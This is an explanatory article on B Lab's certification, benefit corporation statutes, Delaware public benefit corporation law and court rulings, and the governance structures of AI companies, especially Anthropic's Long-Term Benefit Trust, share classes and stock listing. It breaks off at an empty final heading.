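# B Lab, benefit corporations and the public benefit structures of AI companies

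## B Lab, its certification and its campaign for new company laws

B Lab is an American nonprofit organization that certifies companies for how they treat workers, communities and the environment. Companies that pass may call themselves Certified B Corporations, or B Corps. B Lab has also campaigned for laws that create a new kind of company, the benefit corporation, which seeks profit but whose directors must consider the public or other affected people as well as the owners. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, passed its own version in 2013 under the name public benefit corporation (PBC). Two leading developers of artificial intelligence now have PBCs: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is itself a PBC, and OpenAI, whose business is run by a PBC called OpenAI Group. The details of state law, which B Lab helped to shape but does not control, determine how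 much the form requires of these companies and how much it only permits.

### Directors, stockholders and *eBay v. Newmark*

Stockholders invest money in a corporation in exchange for shares, but they do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the executives and makes the largest decisions. The charter, which the founders file with the state, sets the company's basic rules, including its purpose and the voting rights of each class of stock. Because directors manage other people's money, they have fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty for those they serve.

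Delaware law has traditionally required directors to run a company for its stockholders' financial benefit, a view lawyers call shareholder primacy. In practice directors have wide discretion. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and for any rational business purpose, so a board can raise wages or give to charity as long as stockholders might plausibly gain in the end. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2024–2025* (2025), an annual survey from the Grunin Center at New York University's law school, reports that 32 other states responded to a strict Delaware decision of 1986 by passing "constituency statutes", which gave directors more freedom by letting them weigh other interests to varying degrees.

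The Delaware rule had a practical effect in a dispute over craigslist, the classified advertising website. Craig Newmark, its founder, and Jim Buckmaster, its chief executive, ran it as something close to a community service, charging only for job advertisements in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. In 2004 the auction company eBay bought out the only other stockholder. It paid $32 million for 28.4% of craigslist, including $16 million that went to Newmark and Buckmaster. Three years later eBay launched a competing site in the United States, as its agreement with the two men allowed. They asked eBay to sell its shares, and it refused.

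On January 1, 2008, Newmark and Buckmaster, acting as directors, took three steps against eBay. They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that lets existing stockholders buy new shares at a token price if an unwelcome buyer's holding crosses a set threshold, diluting that buyer's stake. This one stopped eBay from buying more stock and from selling its whole stake to a single purchaser. They also staggered the directors' terms, so that eBay's votes were no longer enough to elect one of the three directors. Finally, they offered one new share for every five held to any stockholder who gave craigslist a right of first refusal over its stock. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted the offer and eBay declined, so eBay's holding fell to 24.9%.

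eBay sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist court for company disputes. Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, cancelled the poison pill and the share offer and let the staggered board stand. It was the first Delaware ruling on a private company's poison pill, as Voss (2010), in *The eBay Decision*, noted for the law firm Skadden. Newmark and Buckmaster had argued that the pill would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. Chandler professed admiration for their wish to serve communities and rejected the argument all the same. They had chosen a for-profit corporation and accepted eBay's millions, so they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote.

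That sentence made the case famous, but it is easy to read too much into it. Chandler also found that Newmark and Buckmaster had acted to punish eBay, that they had not proved any distinctive culture existed, and that the pill would have been an unreasonable way to protect one. He applied the scrutiny that Delaware courts reserve for takeover defenses, which is much harder to satisfy than the business judgment rule. He did not order craigslist to charge for anything, and as majority owners they could go on giving the service away.

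The ruling left open whether a company could escape the duty by writing another purpose into its charter, which craigslist had never done. *Corporate Purposes in a Free Enterprise System* (2012), a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, considers an imaginary company whose charter promises employees a three-day week and whose investors all agreed to it. Read strictly, Chandler's words would void even that promise. The comment argues for treating stockholder value as a default that applies only where the parties have not agreed otherwise. The same court leaned that way in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a stockholder's suit over the duties of Meta's directors, when it observed that Meta could have picked a different legal form or different charter terms if it had wanted its board to weigh wider interests. The Grunin Center classes those remarks as dicta, comments that do not bind later courts,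 so an ordinary corporation with a social mission still runs some legal risk. A benefit corporation statute removes much of that risk for companies that opt in.

Twelve days after the craigslist ruling, Jay Coen Gilbert, one of B Lab's founders, published a column about it in *Forbes*. He wrote that under Delaware law "stockholder wealth maximization is the only game in town". This was a stronger reading than the judgment requires, and a useful one for a campaigner. The campaign was already under way by then, and Maryland had enacted the first benefit corporation law that April, five months before Chandler ruled.

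### The founding of B Lab

Coen Gilbert and Bart Houlahan had earlier built AND1, a basketball brand with a policy of fair labor practices and community giving. They sold it in 2005, and the new owners dropped those commitments. B Lab's *20 Years of the B Corp Movement* (2026) traces the organization to this experience, in which nothing in AND1's legal structure obliged the buyer to keep its values. In 2006 the two men founded B Lab with Andrew Kassoy, a friend who had spent sixteen years in private equity. This is an official history and a neat one, but it does explain why they created both a test of how a company behaves and a legal form meant to hold a company to its commitments after its founders sell.

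B Lab's certification came before its campaign for new company laws. In 2007, 81 companies certified and signed a "Declaration of Interdependence". They included an employee-owned flour company founded in 1790, a clog maker and a Philadelphia café. By May 2026, there were more than 10,700 B Corps in 104 countries, according to B Lab's *B Corp Turns 20* (2026). They employ a little over a million people, or about a hundred each on average, so most are small or medium-sized. A few are very large, including the French food group Danone.

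B Lab also cites a study in which over 95% of B Corps stayed in operation during the COVID-19 pandemic, compared with 88% of similar firms. This is weak evidence that certification helps firms survive, because firms that volunteer for a long audit of their conduct may well be more resilient to begin with.

### What the certificate covers

The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) distinguishes two terms that people often confuse: a benefit corporation is a type of company under state law, while a B Corp is a business of any legal type that holds B Lab's certificate. A company becomes a benefit corporation by filing a charter with the state. B Lab plays no part in the filing and cannot undo it.

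B Lab requires the companies it certifies to write consideration for workers, communities and the environment into their governing documents, and for many American corporations this means becoming a benefit corporation. Etsy, the online crafts marketplace, lost its certification over this rule. A benefit corporation, however, does not have to deal with B Lab at all. There is no public sign that Anthropic or OpenAI has ever been certified. Their PBC status comes from Delaware filings and is not evidence that an outside body has examined how they behave.

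For most of its history, B Lab certified companies through the B Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with hundreds of questions on governance, workers, community, environment and customers. Companies earned points for their answers, up to a total of about 200, and needed 80 to pass. B Lab's staff checked the answers. Because only the total counted, strength in one area could make up for weakness in another. For example, a company with generous employee benefits and a careful board could pass despite a poor record among its suppliers.

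This feature led to the most damaging dispute in B Lab's history. In 2022 B Lab certified Nespresso, the coffee-capsule business of the Swiss food company Nestlé, with a score a few points above the pass mark. Fair-trade campaigners and several coffee companies that were themselves B Corps protested, citing the waste from single-use capsules and a 2020 television investigation that had found children working on Guatemalan farms that supplied the company. In February 2025 Dr. Bronner's, a family-owned American soap maker with the highest score of any B Corp, announced that it would give up its certification. It objected to sharing a logo with multinationals that had records of ecological and labor problems and no credible certification of their supply chains.

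B Lab argued in its defense that large companies have the most to change, so a movement that excluded them would change little, and that tougher standards were coming. The first point is a real argument, though it is somewhat at odds with a label that shoppers take as a mark of achievement. Nespresso's certificate showed them that the company had collected enough points, but not where the points came from.

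The revised standards, which B Lab published in 2025, drop the points total. A company must now meet minimum requirements in each of seven topics:

- purpose and stakeholder governance
- climate action
- human rights
- fair work
- environmental stewardship
- justice, equity, diversity and inclusion
- government affairs and collective action

A good result in one area no longer offsets a failure in another. Independent auditors check the results, which also answers an older concern that B Lab wrote the test, marked it and collected an annual fee from the companies that passed. BusinessGreen's *First companies certified under revamped B Corp standards* (2026) reported that the first nine companies met the new standards in June 2026. They are based in seven countries across Europe and North America. Nine out of more than 10,000 certified companies is too few to show whether the minimums are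 strict enough to satisfy a critic like Dr. Bronner's, whose complaint was more about the farms and factories behind a product than about the company selling it.

### The model law and its spread

A company can drop its certification whenever it wants, so B Lab needed legislation to bind future owners. It turned to William Clark, a corporate lawyer in Philadelphia, who drafted the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, a template that state legislatures could adopt whole or amend. B Lab helped draft and pass Maryland's 2010 law, and most of the states that followed based their laws on Clark's text.

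Under the model, every benefit corporation must pursue a "general public benefit", which means a material positive effect on society and the environment taken as a whole. A company may add a narrower purpose, such as improving literacy, but must still pursue the general one. Directors must consider how their decisions affect employees, customers, the community and the environment as well as stockholders. The model does not rank these groups, so a board that has honestly considered all of them may still favor the stockholders every time.

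As a check on its conduct, the company must also publish a yearly report that assesses its social and environmental performance against a standard written by an independent organization. The company chooses the standard, and B Lab's assessment is one of those that qualify. The law does not require an outside audit of the report.

The other provision is a special lawsuit, the benefit enforcement proceeding, for cases where a company neglects its public purpose or its directors fail to consider the people they should. The only parties with standing, the legal right to bring this claim, are the company itself, a director, stockholders above a small ownership threshold (2% in later versions of the model) and anyone else the charter names. A court can order the company to comply but cannot award damages. Workers and neighbors, whose interests the directors must consider, have the most reason to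 enforce that duty, but they usually cannot sue because they have standing only if the charter grants it.

More than 40 states and the District of Columbia now have a benefit corporation law. The Grunin Center gives the number of states as 41 in one place and 42 in another, and lists eight without one, including Michigan and North Carolina. The laws have nearly stopped spreading to new states, and a bill in Mississippi failed in 2025 for the ninth year in a row.

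Nobody knows how many benefit corporations there are. The Grunin Center could verify public records in only 13 jurisdictions, where it found close to 7,000, more than 3,000 of them in Colorado. Even that figure overstates the form's use, since only about 1,000 of the Colorado companies were in good standing with the state in April 2026. Delaware, probably one of the main centers, publishes no usable list.

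In May 2026, B Lab counted 51 jurisdictions worldwide with such laws, a total that appears to include the American states. Italy was the first country to follow the American example, with a law creating the *società benefit* from 2016. Colombia created "benefit and collective interest" companies in 2018. France introduced the *société à mission* in 2019, and requires an independent body to verify that each one is pursuing the mission in its statutes. In 2020, British Columbia became the first Canadian province with a benefit company law.

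Delaware passed a statute in 2013 that was looser than Clark's model. In 2024, when OpenAI was planning to turn its business into a PBC, Kassoy, then B Lab's co-chair, attacked the plan in the *New York Times*. He died the following year. Pioneers Post's *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation?* (2024) summarizes his complaint that Delaware requires a PBC to report on its social impact only once every two years, using measurements of its own choosing. This is far less demanding than the annual audited accounts that most large companies must produce. Kassoy wrote that the public should not have to rely on "unaccountable executives such as Sam Altman", OpenAI's chief executive, to learn whether the company was living up to its principles. B Lab itself does not appear to have taken a public position on AI companies' use of the PBC form.

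## How Delaware's public benefit corporation law works and how companies have fared under it

Delaware's PBC provisions took effect in August 2013 and fill eight short sections (361 to 368) of the state's General Corporation Law. The ordinary rules for Delaware corporations apply to anything these sections don't cover. A PBC therefore has the same kind of board as any other corporation, elected by stockholders in the same way.

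### The named benefit and the duty to balance

Section 362, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires the charter to name one or more specific public benefits. A benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a harmful one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The examples listed include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects. No official checks whether the chosen benefit is ambitious or differs from what the company would do anyway. Delaware's law has only a vaguer phrase about operating "in a responsible and sustainable manner" where the model legislation has a general public benefit.

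Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. As written, this duty is stronger than the one in the model legislation, which only requires directors to consider other groups. But the section assigns no weights to these interests and sets no minimum for any of them. If a PBC sells a medicine and its charter names access to health care, its directors could satisfy the duty by cutting the price and earning less, or by keeping the price high and spending the money on research.

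The same section limits what anyone can do about a bad balance. Directors owe no duty to people merely because the company affects them or its public benefit would help them, so the patients in this example have no claim under the statute. The section also gives directors a safe harbor, treating them as having met their fiduciary duties if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in the decision and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is close to the business judgment rule that protects directors of ordinary companies.

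### The report and the right to sue

The report that Kassoy criticized is due every two years, and the company has to send it only to stockholders. It must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, give factual information based on the board's chosen standards, and assess how well the company did. A charter or bylaw can require more frequent reports, publication or an outside standard, but the statute does not. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020), a law firm's briefing, contrasts this with the many states that require public annual reports and third-party evaluations.

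Section 367 sets out who can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. Listing therefore makes a suit easier to bring when the company is worth more than $100 million. At a company worth $10 billion, plaintiffs need $200 million of stock if it is private, but only $2 million, or 0.02%, if it is listed.

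According to the open casebook site H2O, ordinary Delaware companies have no such minimum for a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. Delaware's benefit corporation law also lets fewer kinds of people sue than the model legislation does. A director who owns no stock cannot bring the claim, and neither can an employee, a customer or a neighbor, even if the charter names them.

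### How the legislature loosened the law

The original act, the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47*, made it hard for an existing company to become a PBC. It also gave stockholders who had not agreed to the change appraisal rights, which let them ask a court to set a fair value for their shares and make the company pay it in cash. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2020 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2020) explains that few private companies would risk having to find that cash. The legislature eased these rules in 2015 and again in a bill that the governor signed on July 16, 2020.

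| | 2013 | 2015 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to become a PBC | 90% of every class of shares, voting or not | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Majority of the voting stock |
| Vote to stop being one | Two-thirds of every class, voting or not | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Majority of the voting stock |
| Appraisal rights when a charter amendment turns a company into a PBC | Yes | Yes, with an exception for listed and widely held shares | No |
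| Extra protection for directors who fail to balance | Only if the charter provides it | Only if the charter provides it | Automatic unless the charter removes it |
| Suits subject to the ownership threshold | Derivative suits | Derivative suits | Every kind of suit |

The legislature made it easier for companies both to adopt and to drop public benefit status. The statute no longer sets a higher voting requirement for dropping it, so a founder who wants the public purpose to outlast a change of ownership now has to write one into the charter.

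The extra protection for directors works through another part of Delaware law, which lets any corporation's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Since 2020, a failure to balance has not counted as disloyalty or bad faith, as long as the director has no conflict of interest. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict. If a PBC has the usual charter clause, stockholders who prove that an unconflicted board neglected the public benefit may win a court order, but not damages from the directors.

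### The first court ruling

No Delaware court ruled on the duties of PBC directors until July 2026. That ruling concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025 MPower urgently needed money, and its loan agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by the end of the month. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already owned about a quarter of its stock and had lent it nearly $109 million. They offered $20 million in new financing, with an option to turn the old debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price they later raised to $2.25. Investors in the previous round, in 2021, had paid $15.50 a share. Using the option would give the two firms almost 85% of the company.

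MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, looked for other offers and approved the financing in March. Investors with more than half of the stock had objected and asked for a stockholder vote, but the company never held one. A group holding nearly 30% of the stock then sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a deal that diluted them less.

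In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*, Cook (2026) dismissed the suit. The main legal question was whether *Revlon*, the strict 1986 decision that had prompted other states to pass constituency statutes, applies to a PBC. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders, and a court will review whether they acted reasonably in doing so. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because the statute requires them to weigh other interests. He suggested that a court might still ask whether the balance they struck was reasonable, but he did not have to decide, since the safe harbor settled the case.

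The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested. To show that it was uninformed, they criticized only the search for better terms, which concerns just one of the three interests directors must balance. They later argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, but they had left this out of their complaint and had no evidence for it. Cook noted that they could have used their right as stockholders to inspect the company's records. He also read the "ordinary, sound judgment" clause as a ban on waste, meaning a deal in which a company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up, but MPower had received money it badly needed.

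The claim against the lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, also failed because of the safe harbor. Most protections for directors only spare them from damages or court orders, so outsiders can still be liable for helping them breach their duties. Under section 365, a protected director has committed no breach, so there was none for the lenders to have aided.

The decision was the first to address PBCs, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco noted in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. It confirms that PBC boards have a great deal of freedom, but MPower's board used that freedom to accept a rescue on its lenders' terms, and nobody in the case was trying to make the company do more for students.

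### Can anyone enforce the duty, and does it matter?

Critics of the form doubt that anyone will ever bring such a case. *Not for Private Gain*, a campaign by AI researchers, legal scholars and others against OpenAI's restructuring plans, called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice". Only substantial stockholders can sue, and they have the least reason to object when a company puts profit ahead of its public benefit. If they do sue, they must overcome the directors' safe harbor. Even a controlling stockholder who cares about the mission can replace the directors but cannot make decisions for them.

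The campaign also pointed out that there had been no reported suit in Delaware to enforce a PBC's social mission. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the form is young and a board that kept its promises would give nobody a reason to sue. The wording of the statute is better evidence for the critics. The ownership threshold is a small obstacle at large listed companies, since many pension funds and charitable endowments could hold $2 million of stock. Shareholders would have more trouble proving that an informed and disinterested board made a choice no sensible person would approve.

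Defenders say the critics are looking for the wrong thing, because the form is useful mainly for the freedom it gives directors. Leo Strine, who became Delaware's chief justice in 2014, wrote that year that one of the statute's most important effects was to exempt PBCs from *Revlon*. Cook quoted the passage in support of his own ruling. Strine argued that the board of an ordinary company, when selling it, can consider only the money for stockholders, while a PBC's board can also consider which bidder would treat employees, customers or the environment best, and can accept a lower bid. After *Drakes Landing* this is no longer just a prediction, although a court may still require the board's choice to be reasonable.

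Some critics fear that because PBCs exist for boards that want to serve the public, judges may conclude that the boards of ordinary companies must serve only their stockholders. The Grunin Center sees support for this fear in the Delaware court's remark that Meta could have chosen another corporate form.

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Weiss argues that ordinary corporations already offer most of what a PBC does, so the choice of legal form matters less than both critics and defenders assume. For example, directors of an ordinary corporation who want to delay a product because it may be unsafe can say that caution is good for stockholders in the long run, since unsafe products bring lawsuits, bad publicity and regulation. If a stockholder sues, the business judgment rule will usually defeat the claim. A startup can also have its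 investors promise in advance not to sue over certain decisions, though courts enforce such promises only when they are narrow and reasonable, and never for intentional wrongdoing.

Custom also protects these directors. Venture capitalists rarely sue founders because they depend on founders wanting their money. Weiss notes that the disputes that do reach a judge tend to concern financing and sales, such as a funding round that wipes out earlier investors. *Drakes Landing*, decided after he wrote, was one such dispute.

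He gives a similar answer to people who worry about greedy directors. Investors who want to hold a company to its mission can negotiate for a veto over particular decisions and write it into the charter, which would be easier to enforce than a general duty to balance. An unusual legal form may also put off investors who are used to the standard one. He argues that a famous company can withstand that, but a typical startup may not.

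His argument is convincing for everyday decisions at a private startup, but less so for a sale. As he acknowledges, when an ordinary company is about to be sold for cash, its directors can no longer justify a decision by its long-run benefit to stockholders, who will have no further stake in the company. PBC status changes what directors may legally do in such a sale. The norms of venture capital also don't carry over to the stock market, where investors don't know the founders and some make a living from confronting boards.

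### Four companies on the stock market

Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs have listed their shares or plan to do so soon, according to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a notice on *Drakes Landing* by the law firm Weil. But the best-known example of what listing can do to a social mission is Etsy, which never became a PBC. When it went public in 2015, it was a Certified B Corp but legally an ordinary Delaware corporation. In 2017 a hedge fund with a small stake attacked its spending and called for changes, and larger investment firms bought shares. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut about a fifth of its staff. Later that year Etsy gave up its B Corp certification instead of converting to a PBC. Conversion then required the approval of two-thirds of the voting stock, and no listed company had done it before.

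PBC status would have given Etsy's directors a stronger defense against a lawsuit, but the investors did not need to sue. They could sell their shares or vote against the directors, as stockholders of a PBC also can. The defenders' argument therefore holds for pressure through the courts but is much weaker for pressure through elections and the share price.

Laureate Education, which ran for-profit universities in many countries, became the first listed PBC in February 2017. A few years later it sold most of its universities, including Walden, a large online university in the US, and paid much of the proceeds to stockholders. Its directors were free to choose a buyer who would serve students well over one who paid more. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they ever did, because the statute does not require a board to explain how it balanced interests in a particular sale.

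In February 2021, Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became the first publicly traded company to convert to a PBC. The amendments had by then reduced the required vote to a simple majority, but more than 99% of the votes cast were in favor, so the conversion might well have passed under the old rule. Investors had little to fear from the change, because Veeva's charter commits it to making the industries it serves more productive and to creating good jobs, which a successful software company would probably do anyway. The conversion shows that large investors will accept the form, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a purpose that cost them money.

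The shoe company Allbirds had a more demanding purpose, environmental conservation, and was already a PBC when it listed in November 2021. Its shares sold for $15 in the offering and nearly doubled on the first day. Sales then fell, losses mounted, and by 2024 the shares were trading below $1, though PBC status did not cause the collapse. In the spring of 2026 the company agreed to sell its shoe business for about $39 million and announced that it would start renting out computing power for AI, an energy-intensive business that fits poorly with a conservation purpose. PBC status did not tie the remaining company to its original mission, because under the 2020 amendments holders of a majority of the voting stock can remove such a purpose from a charter.

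### Two AI companies

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to state records, xAI had ended that status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its nonprofit mission. Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, remained a PBC when Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

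## Anthropic's public benefit corporation, trust and founder control

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 as a Delaware PBC. Its charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This purpose includes building advanced AI and sets conditions on how the company does it. A board could cite it to justify holding back a model that seemed dangerous, or releasing one quickly because it might help to cure diseases.

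### Why Anthropic added a trust

Anthropic's 2023 statement *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the founders thought PBC status was too weak on its own. Even in a PBC, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock. Directors may legally put the public first, but nearly every incentive they have discourages it.

Anthropic argued that this matters more for AI than for most products because of externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the public cannot. AI might threaten national security or disrupt economies, and the law does not yet restrain it as it does other hazardous industries. Anthropic wanted some of its directors to answer to people with no money at stake.

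Anthropic wrote a first version of the trust, called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the documents for its 2021 funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime lawyers redesigned it as the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

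In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead, and its aim is the same as the company's. It has no beneficiaries who can sue, so someone else must be able to enforce it. The trust agreement gives that right to the company and to stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trust exists to restrain these same parties, so they have little reason to complain if the trustees are too lenient.

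The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which elects some of the directors. At first the trust could choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The charter also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major actions. These include the handover of a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of most of the company's shares (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

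The five trustees serve one-year terms. The company chose the first group, and trustees now choose their own successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Trustees can ask the company for information, but it may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

The 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, and the required majority was to grow along with the trust's powers. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority, so outsiders could not tell whether a few large investors could reach it. The trust agreement was still secret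 in October 2026, days before the company filed its prospectus, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

Other companies have gone further in separating control from profit, an approach known as steward ownership. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, put all the voting stock into a perpetual purpose trust and gave the rest, 98% of the shares, to an environmental nonprofit. At the German engineering group Bosch, a charitable foundation owns most of the equity and a separate body of trustees casts most of the votes. In both cases the stewards control the whole company and do not depend on outside investors for money. Anthropic, by contrast, has raised well over a hundred billion dollars from investors, and its trust controls only part of the board.

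### The board after the listing

Until Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, its charter let the trust fill four of the seven board seats. The trust had filled three, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. The fourth had been empty since May. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats elected by common stockholders, and an investors' representative held the last. The vacancy left the trust's directors without a majority, and the chief executive could break a tie.

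Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a board on which directors elected through the Class T share still form a majority. The detail is less favorable to the trust, as Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported for the Associated Press:

- The trust elects three directors by itself.
- Other stockholders elect three, and the founders cast 50.1% of the votes.
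- The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that director can take the seat or lose it. The founders are expected to control this committee.

The trust picks four of the seven directors only if the committee agrees with its choice for the seventh seat, a condition that news reports often omit. If the trust and the committee disagreed, the trust could be sure of only three directors, the same number as the founders. The earlier charter had no such condition, though an unpublished voting agreement may already have limited the trust's choice.

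Stock exchange rules normally require a committee of this kind to be independent of management, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. The trust's control of the board therefore legally allows a founder to have a say over the trust's fourth director.

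### Five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
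| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Class F is a single share. Before it, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Issuing more stock cannot dilute the share's voting power. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing control because the share's votes do not depend on how much other stock they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculated that they could part with 98% and still keep control. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

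The founders' share has two limits. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Ordinary stockholders would then choose the three directors that the founders choose now, but the board would switch to staggered three-year terms, the device that craigslist's owners used against eBay. A hostile investor would need several annual elections to replace those directors and could not replace the trust's own directors.

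For now, this arrangement makes PBC directors' freedom to refuse a high bid redundant at Anthropic. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, an ordinary corporation whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner. At Anthropic, a bidder who bought every share on the market would still have less than half of the general vote, so no one can take over the company unless the founders agree or Class F ends.

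Class N matters most for large technology companies such as Amazon and Google, which both hold it and supply Anthropic with computing power. In November 2026, Google bought more, alongside Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC, for a total of 313 million shares at about $26 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Class N gives its holders the same financial return as Class A but no vote for any director, even for the three seats that other stockholders fill. The shares generally become Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, but the 49.9% limit still applies, so a sale does not threaten the founders' control. Amazon and Google have to rely on commercial influence, which may be considerable because Anthropic needs their data centers and may want more investment from them.

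Anthropic also placed about 847 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company, in a Public Benefit Fund to make donations and otherwise support its mission. The fund gives the public some share of the profits, but it has no vote either.

### How founders and employees could overrule the trust

After the listing, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the stockholders with voting rights. In 2023, a supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trustees. Now any one founder can block the trust's dissolution, so outside investors cannot remove it on their own.

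If the founders' own 50.1% counts toward the majority, they need no other votes. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which suggests that the founders do need other votes. Those votes probably come from Class E, the employees' stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

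Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the trustees wanted to delay a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests and the founders thought it was ready, the founders and employees could join forces and take away the trustees' power. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, an average of almost $44 million each, so many of them would lose a lot of money if a delay hurt the share price. Employees can defeat a board even without votes. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors made its directors take back the chief executive they had just fired.

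Employees might also side with the trustees against the founders if the founders wanted to abolish the trust during a safety dispute, since many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. Giving employees a vote makes sense if they care about the mission more than stockholders do. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that the culture will survive the listing unchanged, now that so many employees are multimillionaires.

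### Who can sue Anthropic

The listing made it far easier to bring a claim that Anthropic's directors have failed in their balancing duty. In May 2026, when private investors valued the company at $965 billion, the statute required plaintiffs to hold 2% of the shares, worth about $19.3 billion. No founder could have met that threshold alone, since each owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company.

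Class A stock began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after an offering at $83 a share that raised $93.5 billion. The lower threshold for suing a listed company, $2 million of stock, was about 24,100 shares at the offering price, or roughly one seven-hundred-thousandth of Anthropic. Many of Anthropic's engineers probably own that much and could sue as stockholders, though not as employees. Class N holders can probably sue too, because the threshold depends on shares owned, not votes.

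The trust cannot bring such a suit itself, because it owns one share with no economic rights, far short of the required 2% of the company or $2 million. If the trustees believed that the board was neglecting the public benefit, they could replace the directors they control, but they would have to find a qualifying stockholder to sue.

Plaintiffs must still prove the same things to get past the safe harbor that protected MPower's directors. A charter purpose as broad as Anthropic's makes it especially hard to show that no sensible person would have approved a decision, since opposite decisions about the same model could both be sensible.

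### Guardians who do too little or too much

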